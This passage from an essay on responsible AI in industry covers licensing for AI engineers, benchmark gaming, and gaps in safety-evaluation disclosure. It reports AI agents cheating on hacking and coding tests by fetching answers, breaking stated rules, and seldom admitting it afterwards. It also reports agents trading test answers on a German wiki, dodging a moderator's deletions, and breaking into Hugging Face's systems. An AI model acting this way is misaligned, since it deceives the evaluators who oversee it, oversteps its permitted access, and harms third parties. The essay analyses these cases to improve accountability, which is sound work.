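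*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. Awareness of ethical problems had grown, and more companies had created specialist roles and regular procedures. Yet more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners often had time for only a superficial check, and some of their colleagues avoided the work because it had so few resources.

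This evidence has considerable gaps. The interview studies in the review averaged 27 participants, and only nine of the review's 161 studies included anyone from Asia. People who agree to discuss responsible AI may also be unusually committed or frustrated. Most of the research concerns fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions, often at companies that are not frontier labs. Colleagues impatient with a debate about fairness might still be appalled by a faked test.

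There is some reason to expect that difference. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 researchers, developers and activists, and found that ethics work gained legitimacy when people could automate it or express it in numbers. An engineer can show that a model failed nine of 100 tests and that the system card reports one failure. That claim is much easier to defend in a technical meeting than a feeling that a product is unfair.

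### Reversing the stigma

If refusing a shortcut also costs an engineer standing, more condemnation of shortcuts may not be enough to deter them. The earlier inequality assumed that refusing was free. If refusing costs R, a person takes the shortcut when

G + R > p(F + sE) + I

In one of the earlier examples, a shortcut with a gain of 10 was not worth taking because the expected loss was 11. If the engineer would also lose 2 by refusing, through lost goodwill or a missed promotion, the advantage of taking the shortcut rises to 12 and it becomes worth taking again. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters who is stigmatized. Max Blankenzee says he left BART labeled a troublemaker. Any attempt to stigmatize AI shortcuts has to remove that label from engineers who object, as well as stigmatize those who cheat.

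Giving objectors some power is a plausible first step, since Link and Phelan found that disapproval does little damage when the people who disapprove lack power. One advocate in the study by Duran and colleagues said that a review committee at their company could stop a product from shipping if it fell below a minimum standard. Duran and colleagues also cite research in which leaders' talk about ethics made employees more willing to dissent.

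The law may help too. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often win support by pointing to regulation, and that privacy ranked first in each of four surveys comparing ethical concerns. That ranking may reflect the strong privacy laws Europe and California already had. In companies with little interest in responsible AI, some advocates present their requests as privacy or security measures, which colleagues already take seriously.

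Companies may instead hire people to satisfy the regulations. Donig calculates in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that ethics jobs fell from 58 per cent of the responsible technology jobs she tracked in 2021 to 8 per cent in 2025, while compliance jobs grew rapidly. Part of the fall in share comes from the growth in compliance jobs. A compliance officer may have more power than an ethicist to stop a release, but only on matters the rules cover.

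### What engineers think their job includes

Some engineers do not see the effects of their work as part of their job. In *Who is responsible for eliminating technology bias?*, Vinson reports a survey of practising engineers by the sociologist Erin Cech. About a third did not believe that technology could be biased. Engineers who drew a sharp line between technical and social questions were less likely to feel responsible for bias. In earlier research, Cech followed engineering students into their first jobs and found that they became less interested in ethics and public welfare during their degrees.

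Teaching engineers ethics may make them more likely to act on ethical issues at work. *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, by Goldenkoff and Cech, describes a survey of over 500 employed engineers from various fields. Those whose formal education had included ethics and public welfare were 30 per cent more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52 per cent more likely to have acted on one. If both figures refer to all the engineers surveyed, trained engineers who noticed an issue were only about 17 per cent more likely to act than untrained engineers who noticed one (1.52 ÷ 1.30 = 1.17). Training would then have worked mostly by helping people see the problem. But no one assigned the engineers to courses at random, and students who already cared about ethics may have chosen degrees that taught it.

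### The case for a licence

The University of Notre Dame's *Cultivating Public Responsibility in Engineering Students* describes a profession as a bargain in which its members accept duties to the public in exchange for the right to keep untrained people out. AI engineers have made no such bargain, though the law professor Chinmayi Sharma thinks they should.

In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) proposes that legislators require a licence to build AI. Applicants would need accredited training, and an independent body of engineers would write a professional code and technical guidelines. A board could fine members, suspend them or revoke their licences. People harmed by careless work could also sue the engineer responsible for malpractice. A court would judge the engineer by the standards of the profession, so a bad result alone would not prove negligence.

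*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) uses the rush to build tools for diagnosing COVID-19 as its main example. A review of 62 AI models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use. Some hospitals were already using such tools, and developers had built, tested and deployed a few of them within four weeks. Under Sharma's scheme, basic mistakes in such tools would be malpractice.

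Sharma expects that a licence would protect engineers from their employers. An engineer told to skip a safety check could reply that doing so would be malpractice, and a company that insisted would risk a lawsuit. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, because AI engineers are scarce enough to demand it, and this would give employers another reason not to issue risky instructions. In an interview published by Fordham University, she adds that a professional body could require labs to share safety discoveries they now treat as trade secrets, much as hospitals share new surgical techniques.

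Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, make a similar case using medicine as the model. The dilemma is that society would benefit if every developer refused unethical work, but each developer has too much to lose by refusing, so they comply. A developer who objects may lose the job to someone else. They argue that a binding professional code would solve this, because it would be "highly unlikely" that another member of the profession would take the refused work. If no company could find willing developers, companies would no longer have to fear more ruthless competitors.

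This last step requires almost everyone to refuse. If a lab asks 20 engineers and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the threat of losing a licence cuts each engineer's chance to 1 per cent, the lab still has an 18 per cent chance of finding someone. In the Missouri case about Bruce Bird, a client easily replaced an architect who would not seal some plans. AI agents make replacement even easier, because an agent has no licence to lose. A licensed engineer would take a risk by instructing an agent, but one willing engineer could supervise many agents.

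BCS has also called for registration. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, compared AI professionals with doctors, whom a regulator can strike off. He wanted chief executives to be accountable as well, which a licence for engineers alone would not achieve.

### Objections to licensing

Critics often say that the field is too young to have settled standards. Sharma cites the legal scholar Bryan Choi, who doubts for this reason that courts should judge AI engineers by a professional standard. She answers that a profession can begin by banning the worst practices and add detail as knowledge improves. Her answer seems right for misreporting, since engineers can agree not to delete failed tests without agreeing which tests are best. It is less convincing for rushed deployment, because someone has to decide how much testing is enough.

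Judging engineers by their profession's standards is also risky, because if every lab skipped a test, an engineer accused of skipping it could call that normal practice. Auditors in 1937 could have said the same about not counting stock. That defence failed in the Hyatt case only because state law had given the engineers the duty. An AI licensing law would therefore need to state a few duties that apply even when common practice ignores them.

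Licensing boards may also serve practitioners' own interests. They can limit entry to keep pay high, and Sharma acknowledges that boards staffed only by practitioners tend to discipline their peers weakly. She suggests giving half the seats to people from other affected fields, or barring board members from practising while they serve. Outsiders would help only if they had the independence and power that the accountants' Public Oversight Board lacked.

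A national licence also has limited reach, because labs can move work to engineers in other countries. Strümke and colleagues point out that medical bodies design their codes to work across different legal systems, but a code is voluntary where no local regulator enforces it. Legislators could instead require a licensed person to approve any model sold in their country, including models built abroad. The United States has a similar rule for foreign auditors whose clients sell shares there. The approval requirement would not cover a model that a foreign lab used only internally.

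The most serious difficulty is that engineers do not decide whether to release a model. Brookings' *Researchers united* observes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, because training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a lab's leaders control the budget. Some people have resigned over their lack of influence, but others will take their place. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* similarly argues that AI researchers whose work ends up in military and surveillance systems often cannot influence how others use it.

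Sharma compares a lab with a hospital, whose board sets the budget but cannot make cuts that would force doctors to commit malpractice. The comparison holds only if the lab needs the engineer's approval, as a property developer needs a structural engineer's seal. An AI licence that only allowed people to call themselves engineers would probably fail, as the American software licence did.

### When an agent writes the code

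AI agents now write most of the code at the leading labs, so engineers there are increasingly responsible for code they did not write. The wider industry is moving the same way. Buntz (2026) cites a survey in which developers estimated that AI had generated or helped with 42 per cent of the code they submitted.

For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI tools. Some of its staff had already handed most of their programming to agents, though the company was not an AI lab. One manager described a developer who had not written a line of code for a month. Another employee feared that the job would turn from building things into reviewing them, "which nobody likes".

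The change upset engineers' pride in their craft, but they still felt responsible for the results. One engineer checked the AI's output line by line. Another said the work "would be a lot faster" if they were not responsible for the code. In Akerlof and Kranton's terms, the ideal that engineers measure themselves against may be moving from writing good code to checking it well. This would bring them closer to auditors and to engineers who seal plans, and it could support a norm against careless testing. The new ideal might not take hold if people keep admiring those who build and regard checking as a chore.

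Norms also spread through conversation, which AI may reduce. According to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers talk to their peers less often and feel less in control of the code when they program with AI. The differences were larger for experienced engineers, who would normally teach newcomers what the occupation expects. At the Danish company, one participant told Alami and colleagues that staff had discussed some of the problems in corridors and at lunch but had never confronted them openly. When people don't discuss problems openly, they can easily misjudge how many colleagues share their worries.

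Engineers who use agents also have a new excuse. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to raise a model's benchmark score, and the agent adds the benchmark's questions to the training data. The engineer reports the new score without checking what the agent did. The engineer did not choose to cheat, but vouched for unchecked work. Daniel Duncan lost his licence after the Hyatt collapse for much the same reason. A profession could apply the same rule here and treat signing for an agent's unchecked work as a failure of duty, whether or not the agent did anything wrong.

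Colleagues would then need to see what the engineer asked for. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes "prompt-and-code reviews", in which reviewers see the engineer's exchanges with the AI alongside the code. Reviewers could use this record to tell whether the engineer requested a shortcut or failed to notice it, which is often impossible when two people have only talked in an office. But the lab owns the record, so customers and rival labs would not normally see it.

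## Benchmark gaming

Labs publish and advertise their benchmark scores, so outsiders have a better chance of catching an inflated score than a shortcut in an internal safety test. A gamed score can now mislead regulators as well as customers. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks, and gaming was a recurring complaint. They point out that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help judge the accuracy of high-risk systems and to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

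### Four ways to inflate a score

The most direct method is to train on a benchmark's questions and answers. Rewording them makes this harder to detect, because many checks look for identical runs of words. A lab can also write new training examples that closely resemble the test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) mentions suspicions that developers do this for SWE-bench, a popular programming test. Writing similar examples is harder to condemn than copying the test, since practice on similar problems may slightly improve real ability.

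Leaks can ruin a benchmark even if nobody cheats. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company dropped this version of SWE-bench, which it had published in August 2024, because some of the tests were faulty and material from the benchmark had leaked into models' training data. Retiring a test this way lets a field correct its scores without first deciding who is to blame.

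A second method is to build many variants of a model, test them all in private and publish only the best result. A lab can also use a different model for each test. It might enter a chatty version in a contest decided by users' votes and a version tuned for mathematics in a maths test, then sell customers a third version that would score lower on both.

The fourth method is to choose favourable comparisons. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) openly report how much test settings can affect scores in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. Their German research consortium's model, Soofi S, at first scored 9.8 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, and Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, scored 5.6 per cent. The test software had been cutting off long solutions before they reached an answer. With a higher length limit, Soofi S scored 79.4 per cent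 and Nemotron 64.0 per cent.

The consortium retested every model with the new settings and described the change. A dishonest lab could have retested only its own model and advertised a lead of 74 points instead of 15.

### How luck turns into a lead

Publishing only the best score from many variants tends to overstate a model's ability, though it looks like the mildest of these methods because the score is genuine. Suppose a lab trains 27 variants of a model, each of which would solve 60 per cent of an endless supply of programming problems, and the benchmark contains 500 such problems. Chance alone gives each variant's score a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500)). If the lab tests one variant, it can expect a score of 60 per cent. The more variants it tests, the higher the best score is likely to be, although none is better than the others.

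| Variants tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 5 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 63.4% |
| 27 | 64.4% |
| 100 | 65.5% |

If the lab retested the winner on new problems, it could expect a score of 60 again.

Suppose a rival has a model that really solves 62 per cent of such problems, and tests it once. The first lab's weaker model would outscore it about a quarter of the time if the lab also tested only one variant, and more than 80 per cent of the time if the lab published the best score from 27 variants. These figures assume that the variants' lucky answers are independent. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so the real inflation would be smaller.

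### Baidu and the weekly limit

The organisers of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, guarded against this danger by keeping the test answers on their own server and letting each team submit results only twice a week. In May 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu claimed an error rate of 4.58 per cent, slightly better than Google's 4.82. In early June the organisers announced that Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make about 200 submissions over roughly six months.

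The test contained 100,000 photographs, so luck affected scores less than in the programming example. The best of 200 equally good and independent entries would beat the average by about 0.18 percentage points. Baidu led Google by 0.24 percentage points. Luck could therefore explain much of the lead, and Baidu's team could also have used the scores to adjust its program.

The organisers barred Baidu from submitting for a year. The company apologised and said a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. Within days it dismissed the head of the team, Ren Wu. He founded an AI company, NovuMind, the same year, so on the four-step scale he was punished but not disgraced.

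Few later cases have ended so clearly. The rule set a numerical limit, and the organisers could check compliance against their own records. They also controlled something Baidu wanted, and the company was willing to hold a particular person responsible.

### Llama 4 and the private tests

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the Arena. Meta disclosed in the small print that the Arena had tested an experimental version tuned for conversation, but customers got a different version.

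Outside researchers spotted the discrepancy within days. The Arena's operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they tightened the policy. They also added the version that customers could download to the leaderboard, where it ranked about 32nd.

About three weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed the Arena on a podcast. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes him saying it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top". Zuckerberg gave this as a reason to distrust benchmarks, and added that the released model had no such tuning. His openness strongly suggests that he did not expect the admission to disgrace anyone.

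Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, described a very different reaction in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He said Zuckerberg was upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the company's whole generative AI group. Many of its members had left, and LeCun expected more to leave.

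LeCun had reasons to be critical, since he was leaving after disagreements about the company's direction, and by his own account he had little to do with the later Llama models. It is also unclear from his story why the group was punished. Llama 4 disappointed many users, and Zuckerberg might have sidelined the group even if every score had been honest. Meanwhile, Meta was offering as much as $100 million to recruit researchers from rivals, so people who had built large models were in great demand.

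Sidelining a whole group is also a poor way to create stigma. It hurts engineers who had nothing to do with the scores, and future employers learn almost nothing from it about who was involved. Models have no bylines, so a hiring manager cannot look up who chose the version of Maverick that Meta sent to the Arena.

At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, described a wider practice in which the Arena let some labs test unreleased models privately and then choose which scores to publish. Meta had tested 27 private variants before the release of Llama 4. The researchers included staff of Cohere, a smaller lab that competes on the same leaderboard, so they stood to gain from exposing the practice, as did the rival reporters who exposed Stephen Glass.

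The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any lab could ask for private tests. No lab faced a penalty, because the leaderboard's rules allowed what the labs had done. The leaderboard was not harmed either. In May, investors put $100 million into the company that runs it.

### The German model that had seen the questions

The Soofi S case of July 2026 involved training on test questions. The German economy ministry funded the model, and a consortium trained it on about 27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) between March and May 2026. One of its most impressive results was on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA benchmark of graduate-level science questions, where the report gave Soofi S 43.4 per cent and Nemotron 33.8. The report attributed the improvement mainly to a late phase of training that concentrated on reasoning.

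In a revised version of the report, the consortium admitted that the training data had contained reworded GPQA questions. It removed GPQA from its average scores. It also withdrew all its results on a group of benchmarks that it had kept out of earlier experiments to provide a more independent check. Soofi S had led the best comparable open-source model by 8.3 points on the English half of that group.

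Droste and colleagues trace the problem to how their software chose data. Researchers usually divide a dataset into one part for training and another for testing, and the software relied on the names of these parts. Such mistakes probably happen because the names can be misleading. A widely used copy of GPQA, for example, labels its questions "train", although they are meant only for testing.

The consortium now checks each dataset against a list of permitted data based on the dataset's original publication. It also searches the final training data for runs of words that appear in its benchmarks. That search should catch copied questions but could miss reworded ones, so the list matters more.

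The scores themselves gave some reason to suspect that questions had leaked. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so Soofi S's lead over Nemotron came to 19 answers. That lead was still out of line with the other results, since Soofi S beat Nemotron by only 1.8 points on the English tests as a whole. Soofi S also beat Nemotron on two older programming tests but lost by 7.1 points on a newer one designed with contamination in mind. Neither pattern proves a leak, because two models can have different strengths, but either would justify a closer look.

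The consortium named its data sources and corrected its report in public, so this looks like an honest mistake, which Bosk would call a technical error, rather than benchmark gaming. The project seems to have kept its standing. In September 2026, *AI made in Germany* (2026), an article on Germany's promotional website deutschland.de, still presented the model as a national achievement.

That mild response was probably right. A lab that keeps its training data secret could make the same mistake without having to admit it, so shaming the consortium would give other teams another reason to publish less about their data.

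### When the model finds the answers itself

Engineers can also blame an inflated score on what the model did during the test. Many current benchmarks give an AI agent a computer and a task, such as breaking into a test system to find a hidden string of text called a flag. An agent may find the flag by searching the web for a published solution, or by reading the file where the test software stores it. Either shortcut raises the score, although the agent has not shown the skill the test is meant to measure.

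*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. In the first round, nobody told the models not to look up answers. They passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating. All but one model cheated at least once. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold.

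The word "cheating" is debatable for that round because the testers had given the agents a web search tool and set no limits on its use, so the fault lay at least partly in the test. The later rounds are stronger evidence. When the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned of automatic failure, the share of attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more after a warning than before it.

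In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published similar tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model broke the rules in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of its 475 runs, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models acknowledged doing wrong less than half the time. The same month, Frischholz reported in *GPT-5.6 Sol* that OpenAI's model had tried to cheat so often on a set of more than 100 coding tasks that METR, an independent evaluator, could hardly give it a score.

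These results make the excuse plausible for an engineer who did not know that agents behave this way. The excuse is much less plausible once engineers know, since they can check for cheating as these testers did. Kouremetis had another AI model read all 1,518 transcripts, ran a separate program to catch what it missed, and had a person settle the remaining disagreements. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the UK institute's findings, the institute has people check the runs behind the capability scores it publishes.

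Labs also have some control over how often their models cheat. The institute said that cheating depends heavily on how a lab trains a model, not just on how capable the model is. In December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

A lab could remove most of the excuse by publishing two figures for every agent test, the share of tasks the model passed and the share it passed without breaking the rules, and explaining how it checked. According to Kouremetis, before Dreadnode's study Anthropic described Cybench as nearly solved in one model's system card without auditing for cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of one set of Cybench runs and 3.4 per cent of successful runs in another, so a lab that relied on them had some reason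 to think the problem was small.

### Leaderboards that are harder to rig

Benchmark designers can also reduce what a lab gains from gaming. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat a leaderboard that combines many test sets as an election in which each test set is a voter that ranks the models. A lab that trains its model on a test set is bribing that voter to rank the model first. They ask how many voters the lab must bribe to win.

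The answer depends on how the leaderboard combines the results. It can average the scores or use the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats on each test set, averaged over all the test sets. Take a leaderboard with 24 test sets. One model scores 50 per cent on each and beats 60 per cent of its rivals, while the leader scores 70 per cent and beats 95 per cent. Suppose training on a test set raises the weaker model's score on it to 100 per cent.

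When models are ranked by average score, the weaker model starts 480 points behind over the 24 sets and gains 50 points for each set its lab trains on, so it overtakes the leader after ten sets. When they are ranked by win rate, it starts 840 points behind and gains only 40 per set, because a win rate can't exceed 100%. Its lab must then train on 21 sets to draw level.

Gordienko and colleagues found a similar gap on a real leaderboard with 24 test sets and 4,507 models. To rank first, the median model had to be trained on 13 test sets if the leaderboard averaged scores, and on 22 if it used win rates. On another benchmark, with 57 subjects and 22 models, it had to be trained on 16 subjects under averaging and 44.5 under win rates. Training on more test sets costs more and leaves more evidence for an investigator to find.

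The median includes many weak models, but a frontier lab usually starts near the top, so it would need far fewer test sets than the median suggests. The calculation also assumes that only one lab cheats. Gordienko and colleagues prove that when models are ranked by win rate, finding the smallest group of test sets to train on is extremely hard for a computer in the worst case, but they warn that a lab may easily find a good enough plan in practice.

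In a 2026 Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and he thinks they are broken but fixable. In 2015 he and Avrim Blum proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder to address the problem of repeated attempts. It shows a team a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the old score stays, and the team learns almost nothing from the attempt.

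With a margin of five points, a lab whose first variant scored 60 in the programming example would usually still have a score of 60 after testing the other 26. But a real improvement of three points would not show up either. A larger test reduces this problem because luck affects the scores less, so the margin can be smaller.

Hardt and his colleagues also propose that evaluators train every model on the same practice material before testing it, because outsiders can't tell how much each lab has already trained its model on material resembling the test. This should remove most of the advantage of preparing in secret, though it would not help against a model that has memorised the actual answers. Labs would also have to let evaluators train their models further, which companies that keep their models private may refuse.

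### Which missing part matters most

Some of the four methods are tolerated more than others. Testing many variants and publishing the best is close to tolerated, since a leading leaderboard allowed it and a chief executive talked cheerfully about tuning a model to reach the top. Labs deny deliberately training on test questions when accused of it, so that practice is at least frowned on. Baidu's breach led to a dismissal, and Meta's may have led to a team losing its influence, but neither case shows that benchmark gaming keeps people out of the field.

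The testing of private variants still needs a clear rule and a gatekeeper to enforce it. People noticed the Llama 4 discrepancy within days, so a low chance of detection was not the main problem. The Arena could require each lab to state how many variants it had tested, and score only the exact version that customers can use. Its own server records the number, as ImageNet's did, so it would not need to rely on the labs' counts. Medical journals made a similar demand when they refused to publish unregistered trials.

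A leaderboard is in a weaker position than those journals. It needs the best models to attract visitors, and a lab that dislikes the rules can leave and publish its own scores. The operators of the main leaderboards would probably have to act together, as the medical editors did.

Conferences have even less power over frontier labs, which can announce a model in a system card or a blog post. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rejects without review papers that lack a checklist about how the authors ran their experiments. But authors may answer "no" to a question and explain why, and a lab can avoid the checklist by not submitting a paper.

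Training on test questions is a different problem, because the rule against it is already clear but the evidence is hidden. Branford and Kraft consider it hard, perhaps impossible, to prove that intentional misconduct is widespread. Outside inspection is missing. Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *Wer prüft, was KI wirklich kann?* argues that the abilities of frontier systems need independent verification. Inspectors could search a lab's training data for benchmark questions without publishing it, or test the model on new questions that only they had seen. If the score fell sharply on new questions of the same difficulty, the lab would have to explain the gap.

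Even when gaming is confirmed, the disgrace would fall on the company unless someone had recorded who made the decision. As with safety tests, someone could sign for each published score, stating how many variants the lab tested and whether anyone had searched the training data for the questions. The signer should have the authority to withhold the score. Baidu's junior engineers made submissions on a team leader's orders, so a system that recorded only who submitted would have put the stigma on them.

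## Undisclosed tampering with safety evaluations

Lab staff run most safety evaluations before release, often on versions of the model that outsiders never see, so a distorted result is harder to catch than an inflated benchmark score. The incentive is also different. A lab wants a high score on a programming benchmark, but it usually hopes a test for dangerous abilities will find nothing, and a weak test can easily miss abilities the model has.

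### From test plan to system card

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. Staff choose tasks that such an attacker would have to complete and set a threshold, the score at which the lab must add safeguards or delay the release. They pick a version of the model, give it tools and a number of attempts, and score what it does. Someone compares the score with the threshold and writes up the result for the system card. Outside evaluators may run their own tests or review the lab's. Decisions at each stage could mislead readers.

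| Decision | How it can mislead | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Staff test a more cautious version than the one customers get | A record identifying both versions |
| Effort spent | Staff allow few attempts or poor tools, then report that the model failed | The number of attempts and the tools allowed |
| Scoring | Staff reclassify bad results after seeing them | Scoring rules dated before the test |
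| Threshold | The lab raises the limit when a model gets close to it | Earlier versions of the limit |
| Results left out | The system card describes nine reassuring tests and omits the tenth | A list of every test that staff began |
| Outsiders' access | Evaluators get too little time or information, but the lab cites their work anyway | The terms of access |

Too little effort in testing is easy to overlook because nobody has to falsify anything. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, a tester who tries once will probably report that it failed. A real attacker can keep trying, and the chance of at least one success is 40 per cent in ten attempts and more than 99 per cent in a hundred.

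Honest evaluators also cannot always test a model as thoroughly as they need to. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reported that it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks and would need more hard ones to do so. A lab could have run the same 38 tasks, left out that limitation and given readers a much more reassuring impression.

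A system card can also become outdated. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) point out in *GardenBench* that developers write the cards for their own models, which lets them leave out failures, and that they often change a model after releasing it. A July trial of their daily benchmark suggested that such changes had made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worse within days. Updating a model is normal, but a lab misleads its customers if it knows an update has weakened a safeguard and keeps the old result published.

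### How little tampering anyone has proved

To prove tampering, an investigator would have to show that staff changed a test, its scoring or its reported results and knew that readers would be misled. Volkswagen is a clear case from outside AI, because independent researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road and the company then admitted that its software cheated on emissions tests. No court or regulator appears to have found comparable tampering with a safety evaluation at a frontier lab, and no lab appears to have admitted to it.

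That could mean tampering is rare, or that current checks are too weak to find it. METR examined both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but later acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Reviewers can spot contradictions in the documents a lab gives them, but may never learn of a test the lab chose not to mention.

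In the best-documented cases, people outside the lab learned something important late or only in part, but there is no proof that staff altered a result.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that it kept mostly private so that models could not train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems; earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support only after this announcement. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know.

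Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said in January 2025 that the contract had stopped Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time o3 was announced. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The public version of o3 solved only about 10 per cent of the problems when Epoch tested it that April. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released version differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, and Epoch used a different selection of problems and possibly less computing power.

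FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, but a lab could fund a safety test on the same terms. If readers don't know that the lab paid for the test, they have no reason to ask whether it saw the answers.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its regular risk reports, Anthropic assesses, among other things, how much AI is speeding up its own research. Faster research leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives. In the public version of the August *Risk Report* (2026), the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

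*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the version it kept private. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

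In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had therefore understated the acceleration, though nobody has shown that its statement about this was false. A company that owes $1.97 million can truthfully say it owes less than $2 million, but a lender checking whether it is about to breach a $2 million limit needs the actual figure.

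In May, an earlier review by METR (2026) found a plainer mistake in Anthropic's February risk report, which had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with that report's conclusion too, but only because of later evidence, and it judged the evidence in the report inadequate. The miscount looks like a slip, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to deceive.

METR published a longer study on the same day as its November review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed from the published study most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

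A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's reason for keeping the details from rivals is plausible, but it applies much less to a copy that only the committee would read.

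METR could criticize the August report because Anthropic had let it compare the public and private versions. A lab that shared nothing would have avoided the embarrassment. If colleagues judge labs only by the faults that outsiders find, the most secretive lab will seem to have the fewest faults.

### Fifteen thousand edits to a German wiki

From May to July 2026, AI agents used DseWiki, a dormant German website for programmers, as a message board. Reuters reported that they made more than 15,000 edits, and according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), they were trading answers to a timed test. According to Willison's timeline, a moderator cleaned up the first posts on 2 June, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies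 with names beginning "ZZZ". The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst in early July.

The activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI web addresses visited the wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers who discovered the edits, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. The two researchers found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. The public learned of the edits from Reuters in early September, more than ten weeks after the main burst ended.

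Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* cites people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI kept quiet while executives dealt with another incident, in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated and that it had acted in good faith. It also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. The company later acknowledged that its agents had used wikis in this way. Calcalist's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* reports that the company said the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing such behaviour.

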